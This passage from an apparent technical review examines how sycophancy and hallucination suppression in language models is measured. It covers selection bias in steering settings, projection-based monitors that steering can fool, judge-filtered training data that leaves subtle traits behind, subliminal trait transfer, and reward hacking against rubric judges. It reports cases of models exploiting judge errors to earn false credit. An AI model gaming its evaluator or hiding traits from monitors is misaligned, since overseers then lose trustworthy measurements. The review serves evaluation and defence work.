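| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.0 points | 4.5 points |

The last column is usually more realistic because teams try every setting on the same questions, and a question that happens to draw candid answers will do so under most settings. Error common to all settings doesn't affect which one scores highest. If a fraction $\rho$ of the error variance is common, the bias shrinks to $c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

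A clear winner also reduces the bias. With two settings, independent errors and a true difference of $d$ points between them, the formula is

$$\text{bias} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

At a standard error of 4 points, the score of the chosen setting is too high by an average of 2.3 points when the settings are equally good, and by about 0.2 when one is truly 12 points better. Best-of-several bias is therefore most serious when a team compares settings that hardly differ, such as strengths of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5.

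Noël estimated how much reporting the best layer inflated scores in an earlier study of test awareness in 15 models. Because neighbouring layers behave alike, Noël estimated the number of independent tries in each search, which ranged from 4 to about 45 depending on the model. Choosing the best layer accounted for about 30% of the typical reported score. The study's main conclusion, that scores rise with model size, still held after correction. The bias was similar for small and large models, so the correlation between score and size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56.

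The best-scoring setting may owe part of its lead to irrelevant features that the rubric counts as the trait, as well as to random error. Suppose that across ten settings the true reduction in the trait has a standard deviation of 6 points, the spurious reduction due to the rubric has one of 3, and the random error has one of 4. If the three are independent and normally distributed, the best-scoring setting is expected to appear about 12 points better than the average setting. Each source contributes in proportion to its variance, so about 7 of those points come from the trait, 2 from the rubric's errors and 3 from random error. Testing the chosen setting on fresh questions removes the 3 points due to random error but leaves the 2 due to the rubric.

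As a control, Kelkar and colleagues also steered with ten random vectors, which gives an idea of what selection alone could achieve. On Qwen, at the strength used for the role vectors, these lowered the sycophancy measure by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91. If the effects are roughly normal, we would expect the best of ten such vectors to lower it by about 2.2, more than the 1.97 achieved by the purpose-built vector. Testing the best random vector on new questions of the same kind might well confirm the fall, because a random vector can have a real effect on how a model chooses between two letters. The share of sycophantic choices fell by only 1.6 points on average with random vectors, compared with 20.9 with the purpose-built one. On Gemma, the random vectors had very little effect on either measure.

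Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that the layer, the coefficient and similar choices mainly affect how strong a direction appears, and have less effect on whether it is present. Reporting the best setting is therefore reasonable for a team that only wants to show that a sycophancy direction exists, but it is a poor way to estimate how much sycophancy the vector removes.

### Tuning on separate questions

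The standard remedy is to choose the setting on one set of questions and report its result on another. Any luck that raised the setting's score on the first set does not carry over to the second, so the part of the bias due to noise disappears.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) split each of 40 behavioural datasets, most of them model-written, using 40% to extract the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% to test. One layer per model worked well for nearly all the datasets, so they used it in every later experiment. Choosing one layer for all the datasets is much less likely to favour a layer that scored well by chance than choosing a new one for each trait.

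*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) also chose the layer and strength on validation data. To limit side effects, it discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary, unrelated instructions. Untargeted behaviours still changed substantially. Steering against hallucination, for instance, shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Tuning on separate questions gives a fair estimate for the target behaviour, but it can't prevent such shifts.

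Kelkar and colleagues split 300 questions into a tuning half and a test half. For each vector, they tried eight non-zero strengths, four in each direction, and picked the one whose effect differed most from that of random vectors at the same strength. This is better than picking the strength with the largest fall, which could be one at which any vector would disrupt the model. They repeated the tuning with five random seeds, fixed the strength chosen most often, and tested it on three further splits.

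The two halves of each split were separate, but pooling the seeds created some overlap between tuning and test questions. Of the 150 test questions in each of the three splits, 19, 18 and 22 also appeared in the tuning half of another split. The team disclosed this overlap but didn't measure its effect, which is probably small. If tuning had exaggerated the effect on the repeated questions by 6 points on a 100-point scale, the average over all 150 would rise by less than one point. A more important limit is that both halves use the same format, a forced choice between two answers. Steering may change that choice without changing what the model writes, or the reverse. In one of the team's examples, Gemma as Skeptic disagreed with the user in its written answer, but its forced choice stayed the same.

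The team also tested whether steering had just made the model contrary. They gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims, and with the Skeptic and Judge vectors it still gave the correct fact in all 16 cases. The original keyword-based scorer marked only 9 of the answers from the purpose-built vector as correct, partly because it counted an explicit agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. A later review by an AI model raised this to 16. The reviewer knew which vector had produced each answer, and most of the saved answers were cut off at 500 characters, so the results are encouraging but only modest evidence that steering had not made the model contrary.

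Ye and colleagues' main results give the best score over a grid of layers and strengths, measured on the same questions used to choose the setting. They acknowledge that this may overstate what a single preselected setting would achieve. Reusing the questions turned out to matter little when they repeated the central comparisons on five random splits, choosing the layers and strength on validation questions and scoring on test questions. The table shows how much better vectors from the last prompt token did than vectors averaged over answers alone.

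| Model | Advantage, best setting on the reported questions | Advantage, setting chosen on validation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 points | 19.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 points | 28.7 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.5 points | 28.1 points |

The advantage shrank by less than a tenth on every model. It held up because most targets had 100 questions, the differences were large, and both kinds of vector had benefited from the same search, so much of the bias cancelled in the comparison. That cancellation also means the table can't show how much the search had inflated each score separately. A team that tunes a sycophancy vector on twenty questions and compares it with an untuned model has none of these protections.

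### Transfer to other tasks and personas

A vector can work on new questions and still fail when the task changes. Subbiah and colleagues first tuned each vector on five random questions from the extraction set. They tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then searched around the best setting in steps of 0.1. If scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over five questions has a standard error of about 9. If the errors are also independent, the top score among ten equally good settings would overestimate the true average by about 14 points. The team reported its first results on the extraction tasks with the same judge, and called them the "best case scenario".

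They then used the tuned vectors on new tasks, asking the models to write summaries and emails in the preferred style. Many preferences came through much more weakly, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models. The tweet style, however, became more pronounced.

The size of the loss is hard to interpret because the judge changed along with the task. GPT-4.1-mini scored the extraction tasks from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. The team attributes the differences to both the task and the judge. The traits were also mostly stylistic, and the team was trying to add them, so suppressing sycophancy might transfer better or worse.

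Applying several vectors at once caused further losses. With two vectors, the average trait score was 16 to 40 points lower than with each vector alone, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. The researchers suggest that the strength may need retuning whenever the number of vectors changes. If so, a team that suppresses sycophancy, malice and hallucination together would reuse the same trait evaluations each time it added a vector.

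Tan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that, for several behaviours, steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. Some vectors also worked better when the trait answer was option A, and others when it was option B, although the team had balanced the positions during extraction. When they changed the system prompt or the user's prompt, vectors that had worked well generally still worked, but less strongly on average. The models were Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which are now old, and every question was multiple choice. But wrong-way effects are easy to look for in any model, and a team that reports only the mean trait score will miss them.

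The steering direction for a trait can change with the persona a model adopts. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* describes re-extracting vectors for the same traits while the model was prompted to adopt different personas. The vectors differed materially between personas, and those differences matched differences in how well the vectors steered and detected the trait. A sycophancy vector extracted from the default assistant may therefore work less well when the same model plays a teacher or a companion, and testing the vector on new questions to the default assistant can't reveal this.

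### Preventative steering

With preventative steering, the main choice is again the strength, but testing each strength requires a new training run, so it is tempting to use the same small evaluation both to choose the strength and to report the results.

The fact-learning experiment described earlier used the same 20 questions, with ten answers to each, to choose the steering strength and to show that the method had worked. After trying a range of strengths, the researchers compared the two steering methods at the strengths that brought hallucination back to its starting level of about 20, which were 1.25 for preventative steering and 2.0 for subtraction. Because they chose these strengths for returning hallucination to its starting level, that return can't also count as an independent result.

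The comparison of what the models remembered is more trustworthy, because the questions on new facts were not used to set the strength. Random error in the hallucination scores could have made one strength slightly too high or too low, but that seems unlikely to explain a 42-point gap in favour of preventative steering.

The same researchers also applied preventative steering while training on ordinary medical data, which does not normally increase sycophancy or hallucination. Both trait scores fell from their usual level to about zero. Here they reported results across the whole range of strengths, so they did not exaggerate the effect by selecting the best setting. They also checked general knowledge, which hardly changed, but they did not use a second measure of either trait.

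Tang and colleagues avoided choosing a strength by reporting results at all 13 strengths for each model. They took the layers for the two smaller models from earlier research and used the layer at the same relative depth for the largest model. This protects the results from lucky choices made during the study. But if the earlier researchers chose those layers using the same rubric and similar questions, some of the selection bias would carry over.

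Tang and colleagues' results were much less favorable to the method. Fine-tuning without steering had raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy was still at 28 in Llama-3.1-8B, 60 in Qwen2.5-7B and 76 in Qwen2.5-14B, and hallucination stayed at 70 or above in all three. At a strength of 1.25, hallucination was still above 96, although the same strength had brought it back to its starting level in the fact-learning experiment. Tang and colleagues steered one layer instead of all of them, and their training data was meant to bring out the trait. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but they do show that a strength tuned in one study is a poor guide to what will work in another.

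The hallucination vector had a larger unintended effect on compliance with harmful requests. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 91% of these requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 6% at the highest strength. For sycophancy, the changes were smaller, and their direction varied between safety benchmarks. On the largest model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark and fell from 67% to 61% on another. Each result comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval, so the smaller differences could be noise.

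### Why projection cannot confirm the result

Instead of asking a judge, researchers can measure a trait inside the model by projecting its activations onto the trait vector. For an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and a vector $\mathbf{v}$, the projection is

$$p = \frac{\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

A high value suggests that the trait is active. This measurement seems useful as a second check because it doesn't require questions about sycophancy, a rubric or a judge.

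The projection onto a trait vector stops being an independent measure of the trait once a team has used the same vector to change the model. If the team subtracts $\alpha \mathbf{v}$ at a given layer, the projection at that layer falls by exactly $\alpha \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert$, whatever the model then writes. Subtracting a random vector of the same norm would lower the projection onto that random vector by the same amount.

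With preventative steering the link is less direct. Suppose the fine-tuning data pushes the projection towards some level $a$. During training, the added vector supplies $c \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert$ of that, where $c$ is the steering strength, so the weights need to supply only the rest:

$$p = a - c \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert$$

If the model's projection starts at 2 and fitting the training data requires 8, a vector that adds 5 leaves the weights to learn to produce only 3. The projection is then 3 once the developer removes the vector, compared with 8 after ordinary fine-tuning. Real training will not compensate this exactly, but the method is designed to lower the projection along this one direction.

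The projection can't detect sycophancy that the model has learned to express along another direction. This is plausible, because Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy with vectors almost at right angles to the purpose-built one. In Tang and colleagues' hallucination experiments, for example, the judge still scored the trait at 95 in Llama after training with the strongest steering. Measuring only the projection might have shown a steady decline as steering strength increased, making the method appear to work.

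Building a second vector helps only if it differs enough from the first. Subtracting the first vector lowers the projection onto it, and automatically lowers the projection onto the second by that amount times the cosine similarity of the two vectors. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests, vectors rebuilt with a different judge had a similarity of at least 0.93 to the originals, so the second projection would fall at least 93% as much as the first. With a similarity of 0.37, typical of Noël's different framings, it would fall a little over a third as much.

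Projections onto trait directions can be informative when nobody has steered the model along those directions. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked models during fine-tuning along seven trait directions, including sycophancy. They fitted a statistical model that used movement along these directions to predict how often GPT-4o would judge a model's answers misaligned. On 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. This supports using projection during ordinary fine-tuning as a warning method that takes little compute.

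A large movement did not always mean danger. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Harmless training data could also cause large movements. Nghiem and colleagues told such cases apart by using all seven measurements together. They warn that the monitor may need recalibrating when the training method changes.

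Preventative steering directly affects the quantities the monitor uses, so a relationship learned from ordinary training runs may not hold when a developer has deliberately pushed one of those measurements down. To recalibrate the monitor, a team would have to train models with preventative steering and judge their behaviour separately. Those judgments would already provide the independent check that the projection was meant to provide.

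## Filtering training data with the judge that later scores the model

A team can also suppress a trait before training starts by removing the examples that would teach it. A judge-based filter drops examples that the judge scores above a threshold for the trait. A projection-based filter drops examples whose activations, averaged over the answer, project furthest onto the trait's steering vector.

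Preference data pairs each prompt with an accepted and a rejected answer, and training makes the accepted one more likely, so the filter looks at the difference between the two answers. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched a vector for the unwanted behaviour. Ranking 378,341 pairs this way cost about $30, compared with $500 for a judge.

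The projection filter takes less compute, but it still depends on the judge because the judge usually selects the answers that define the vector. Xiao and Aranguri likewise used GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings to select the 150 prompts from which they built their vector.

### What the filter leaves in the data

A filter removes the examples in which the judge recognises the unwanted behaviour, and the model trains on the rest, including any that the judge missed. If the team then tests the model with the same rubric and judge, the test will tend to miss the same kind of behaviour in the model's answers. This applies to any data that a judge has filtered, including transcripts of honeypot tests, which give a model a staged chance to misbehave. Filtering doesn't push the model to exploit the judge's errors, whereas rewarding the model for the judge's score can.

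Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training examples are sycophantic. Of these, 600 are overt, such as gushing praise for a poor business plan, and 400 are subtle, such as a polite review that leaves out the plan's main flaw. The judge catches 95% of the overt cases and 20% of the subtle ones, and raises no false alarms.

| Examples | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt sycophancy | 600 | 570 | 30 |
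| Subtle sycophancy | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| No sycophancy | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 | 9,350 |

The filtered data still contains 350 sycophantic examples, or 3.7%. If the judge is deterministic, running it again finds none, because the first pass removed everything it would flag. This result doesn't measure the judge's quality, since a judge that had caught only one example would also find none the second time. Filtering also raised the share of subtle cases among the sycophantic examples from 40% to 91%.

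A trained model writes new answers, so the judge may still flag some of them after filtering. Suppose each model shows sycophancy at the same rate and in the same mixture as its training data, and the judge catches the same share of each kind as before. The judge then finds sycophancy in 6.5% of answers from a model trained on the unfiltered data and 1.0% from one trained on the filtered data, while the true rates are 10% and 3.7%. The team would report a reduction of 85% when the real one is 63%. In percentage points, the judge slightly understates the fall because it also missed subtle sycophancy in the unfiltered model, but it makes the remaining sycophancy look almost four times rarer than it is.

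This calculation assumes the judge misses subtle cases at random, but its misses are probably systematic. Perhaps the rubric covers praise and agreement but not omissions, and the 80 subtle cases the judge caught also contained some praise. The other 320 would then contain only omissions. A model trained on them would learn to leave out flaws without praising anything, and its score could be close to zero.

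### When the trained model inherits the subtle form

The trained model will inherit the subtle sycophancy only if the few remaining examples are enough to teach it and the other 9,000 do not teach the opposite in similar situations. If many of those 9,000 review business plans and name the main flaw, the model may learn to do that instead. The evaluation will miss the sycophancy only if it stays subtle. A model that generalises from leaving out flaws to open flattery will get a high sycophancy score, even though the judge missed the examples that taught it.

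A few percent of the training data can be enough to teach a model a trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* describes an experiment that taught a Llama model each of five traits, including conflict avoidance and overconfidence. For each trait, researchers rewrote the answers to 5% of prompts in a fine-tuning dataset and added preference pairs showing the trait for 5% of prompts in the next stage. But the rewritten answers were written to show the trait and appeared in both stages, so 320 subtle cases in one dataset might have less effect.

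Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, directly tested the effect of filtering errors, using data in which most answers show both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. In one of their six setups, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model learns both to introduce itself and to be sycophantic. They use a form of inoculation prompting that pairs only the mixed answers with a prompt requesting the unwanted trait and gives the clean answers ordinary prompts.

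They had constructed a clean and a mixed answer to each request, so they could imitate a filter's errors by swapping one for the other. Treating mixed answers as clean substantially increased the unwanted trait on prompts that did not ask for it, while treating clean answers as mixed had little effect. This favours a strict threshold when clean examples are plentiful, although false alarms do more harm in ordinary filtering, which discards the flagged example instead of keeping it under another prompt.

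Dymkiewicz and colleagues constructed the answers themselves and so knew which were clean, which meant the labels did not depend on a judge with possible blind spots. Trait-specific judges then scored most of the traits, and a separate set of 48 questions tested for broader misalignment. The swapped answers showed the unwanted trait as openly as the other mixed answers did, so the judges could detect it in the trained models. The experiment supports the claim that what a filter misses reaches the model, but it doesn't test whether an evaluation would miss it too.

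### Experiments that retrain on filtered data

There is little direct evidence for the whole argument. A full test would train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then score both with the judge used for filtering and with an independent measure. Each of the closest experiments lacks part of this design, and most concern harmful compliance or writing style rather than a generated trait evaluation.

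Xiao and Aranguri's experiment comes closest to this case. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers publish its training data. To make the preference data, the developers sampled answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them with a rubric. Some accepted answers complied with harmful requests that the rejected answers refused. Before training on this data, the model almost always refused harmful requests that ended in a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Afterward, it complied with 7.6% of them.

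The researchers used a toxicity judge to rank each pair by how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs, retrained the model from the same starting point and measured harmful answers again.

| Pairs removed | Chosen at random | Toxicity judge | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
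| 30,000 | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

When the judge selected which pairs to remove, removing the first 3,000 gave all the benefit, and removing ten times as many brought no further improvement. We would expect this if no examples the judge could recognise were left, although the remaining harm could also come from pairs that are not toxic. Differences of about a point may be noise, since the results for random removal varied by 1.5 points.

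GPT-5-mini scored the retrained models by rating how toxic or harmful each answer was, which is nearly the same question the filter's judge had answered. It still found harm in more than 3% of answers after judge-based filtering, so an evaluation can evidently detect some of what a filter leaves behind even when both use a similar question. The remaining behaviour here was open compliance with a harmful request, which is much easier to recognise than a missing criticism.

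Such an evaluation could miss many harmful answers even if its labels mostly match a person's. A person labelled 250 answers that GPT-5-mini had classed as harmful and 250 it had classed as clean, and agreed with it on 90.6% of them. Suppose the disagreements were split evenly, so that about 9% of the "clean" answers were really harmful. Because most answers are classed as clean, even this error rate would add many harmful answers to the total. If the error rates were the same in both models, filtering by the vector would have reduced harmful answers from about 16% to about 12%, rather than from 7.6% to 2.9%. The actual split may well be more favourable, but the overall agreement figure doesn't show what it was.

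The judge and the vector also pointed to different source models. Xiao and Aranguri looked for the language models whose accepted answers appeared most often among the top-ranked pairs, relative to how many they had contributed. The judge's top four were versions of Yi, Tulu, Mistral and MPT, while the vector's were two versions each of InternLM and Gemma. Removing every pair that involved the judge's four reduced harmful answers to 3.0%, compared with 2.3% for the vector's four. This is not a fair comparison of the two rankings, because the vector's four had written about three times as many accepted answers as the judge's four.

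Filtering by source can remove subtle examples of a trait that the judge misses. If one model wrote most of the sycophantic answers in a dataset, the judge needs to flag only enough of them to identify that model. Dropping all of that model's answers then removes the rest, but also discards many harmless ones.

### Measuring the result without the filter's judge

*Anatomy of Post-Training* includes several tests in which the final measurement was separate from the filter. For formatting such as bold text, tables and emojis, the researchers filtered training data with probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) and other interpretability tools. They then measured the formatting in the trained model's answers with a text search. Removing the flagged tokens worked well, but some probes trained to find one kind of formatting also reduced the others, because they had learned to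 detect formatting in general. The researchers could see this because the text search counted each kind separately.

Removing tokens suppressed a habit of mentioning goblins better than it suppressed diffuse traits such as formality. GPT-4.1 scored these results, and GPT-4.1-mini had written the examples that defined the filter's directions. Because the two models are closely related, GPT-4.1 is a less independent check than a text search. Sycophancy is also diffuse, since a misleading review can consist entirely of harmless sentences.

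In another test, the researchers searched preference data for patterns typical of questionable fan fiction and removed the matching examples. The behaviour still grew somewhat during preference training, as measured by GPT-5.5's ratings of the model's stories on a seven-point scale. The researchers found many more such examples in data from an earlier training stage, and they suggest that related examples in the preference data amplified what the model had already learned. So even a filter that catches every bad example in one dataset can leave the behaviour in the model.

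Sycophancy gave a similar result. A sycophancy probe found few clear cases in the preference data beyond some answers about physics, yet the model scored high on outside sycophancy tests. It had already scored high before preference training, so the trait probably came from earlier data. However, the experiment can't rule out that the probe missed subtle sycophancy in the preference data.

### Traits passed on through data that looks clean

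Training data can carry a trait that even a careful reader could not find. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs that are unrelated to it. They told a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misalignment also passed through numbers, even after the team removed those with negative associations.

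In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) repeated this with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase statements on unrelated subjects. GPT-4o-mini rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed mentions of the animal. They then trained another GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining paraphrases. When the animal was the dolphin, the trained model named dolphins 19 points more often than a control trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles and under 4 for three other animals. The dolphin effect was almost as large when the sentences insulted dolphins.

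A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. Both judges checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning and did not score them for a preference, so this did not test a trait rubric. But their agreement suggests that a second judge's approval does not prove that data is safe to train on.

Subliminal learning doesn't demonstrate the shared blind spot, however. The preference was invisible in the training data, but the student named the animal when asked. Gisler and colleagues measured the preference by matching words, and an ordinary trait judge would have noticed it too. Their result weakens the case for the filter but gives some reassurance about the evaluation, provided that a team tests the trained model and doesn't rely on a clean report about its data.

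*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a nearly constant direction, much as adding a steering vector would. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student trained to reproduce them learns a similar shift. When the team removed that direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost none of the trait passed on. Four animal preferences that steering could not produce in Qwen also did not pass on. Sycophancy and malice respond well to steering, so they may be good candidates for transfer.

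The effect depends on narrow conditions. Blank and colleagues found that a direction from one model helped little in predicting another model's outputs, which fits earlier findings that transfer mostly requires a teacher and student built from the same model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on (a LoRA adapter). OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear how far this limit applies to the experiments with GPT-4.1 nano. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new kinds of training task and a method for identifying and preventing it. Those tests also used animal preferences, and the strength of transfer varied widely. Through summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely,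 while one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

The result of a trait evaluation can also depend on the system prompt used at test time. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt, the best student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourites. With Qwen's default prompt, the figure was 1%, below the untrained model's 9%. A team that fine-tunes a model on its own filtered outputs should therefore run the trait evaluation with both the training system prompt and the one it plans to deploy.

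## Training against a rubric as the reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method can reward a model for a low trait score, which filtering never does.

Almost all the published experiments use rubrics that measure answer quality, mostly on medical and scientific questions, so any conclusion about trait suppression is an inference. The training method would be the same, but a sycophancy rubric differs from a medical one in ways that could make the problem better or worse.

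### How the reward works

Each training prompt has its own list of criteria. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and to 0 if it does not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

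$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a user claims that their new business will grow by 40% a month and asks for comments on the plan. A sycophancy rubric for this prompt might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the plan's main flaw | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Suggests a next step | 3 | No | Yes | No |
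| Praises the user | −4 | Yes | No | No |
| Endorses the growth figure | −8 | No | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.65** | **0.75** | **0.60** |

Answer A opens with a compliment but names the flaw. Answer B leaves the flaw out, but training would favour it because it contains no flattery and never openly endorses the growth figure. Even an empty answer gets 0.60, because it avoids both faults.

Mahmoud and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, 16 in their case. The method compares each reward $R_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group:

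$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Training against a rubric fits a model to the judge much more closely than choosing a steering vector does. A team that tries 50 steering settings picks the best of 50 scores. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the judge scored about a million answers (12,519 prompts, 16 answers each, five times over). The effects also accumulate, because training makes a rewarded phrase appear in more of the next answers, where it earns more reward.

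Dividing by $\sigma$ can turn a tiny scoring error into a strong training signal. Suppose 15 of the 16 answers get the same reward and one gets slightly more because the judge gives higher scores to answers containing the word "frankly". That answer's $A_i$ is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whether the extra reward is 0.01 or 0.5. In trait suppression, this could matter most near the end of training, when nearly every answer already has a low sycophancy score and the judge's errors account for much of the remaining variation. Random errors would tend to cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias toward "frankly" would not.

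Rewards can bunch together at the top of the scale. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that at one checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), all eight answers received full credit in 41.2% of the groups. The model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are identical, but a small error in one of those rewards is enough to score one answer above the others.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

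A rising reward can be misleading because the judge may give credit that the rubric doesn't support, or because the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measure these two problems separately.

Suppose a user insists that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol when it is not. Before training, the model praises the question and agrees. After training, it drops the praise but still yields, replying that the user knows their own body best. If the rubric requires the answer to correct false claims, a judge that passes this reply has made a mistake that a better judge could catch. If the rubric covers only praise and flattering language, the judge is correct to give a low sycophancy score, and replacing the judge will not help.

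Mahmoud and colleagues looked for judge errors by having other judges apply the same rubric to the same answers. They looked for gaps in the rubric by asking judges to compare answers without seeing it.

### When the judge gives too much credit

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, pairing medical or science prompts with a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the results but was not used in training.

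The exploitation rate measures how much of the model's newly earned credit the panel rejects. The team compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts per domain. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, let $N_{i,k}=1$ if the training judge gives credit at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one. Let $J_{i,k}=1$ if all three reference judges reject that credit. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

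If the training judge newly credits 200 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 90 of them, the rate is 45%.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
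| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate rose by a similar amount when the team repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

Training with the weak judge still improved the model at first. In the medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The model's score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, also rose and then fell, from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200 and then to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

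The exploitation rate can rise even if the model isn't finding new tricks any faster, because as real improvements run out, a constant number of false credits makes up a larger share of new credits. The declines in the panel's reward and the HealthBench score are better evidence that the later training did harm.

The rates for the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues consider all their rates lower bounds, because a credit counts as false only if three judges reject it. But when they compared the judges with human experts on separate answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–28% could be the panel's own mistakes. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less often, which makes the difference between the weak and strong judges more reliable.

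The team sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds of error. The examples in the last column are invented and show what each kind might look like with a sycophancy rubric.

| Error | Share | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The rubric asks the answer to identify the user's mistake and correct it, but the answer only identifies it. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer mentions that "views differ", and the judge counts this as disagreement. |
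| Accepting a related but different point | 29.4% | The answer criticises the plan's layout, and the judge counts this as criticism of the plan. |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer errors of the same kinds.

Asking the judge to quote evidence can help with some of these errors. In *OPD Before RL*, the judge sometimes gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. The scores fell when the researchers told it to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. A sycophancy judge could make a similar mistake with an answer that promises complete honesty and then agrees with the user. If the judge had to quote a sentence that corrects the user, it would not find one.

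Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the model's own prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. They then calculated how probable the model found those answers with the rubric in the prompt, and how probable without it. Writing $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token, the signal is

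$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

The value is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In all four runs, its correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. A team could calculate the same value for a sycophancy rubric, but it measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

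### When the rubric leaves something out

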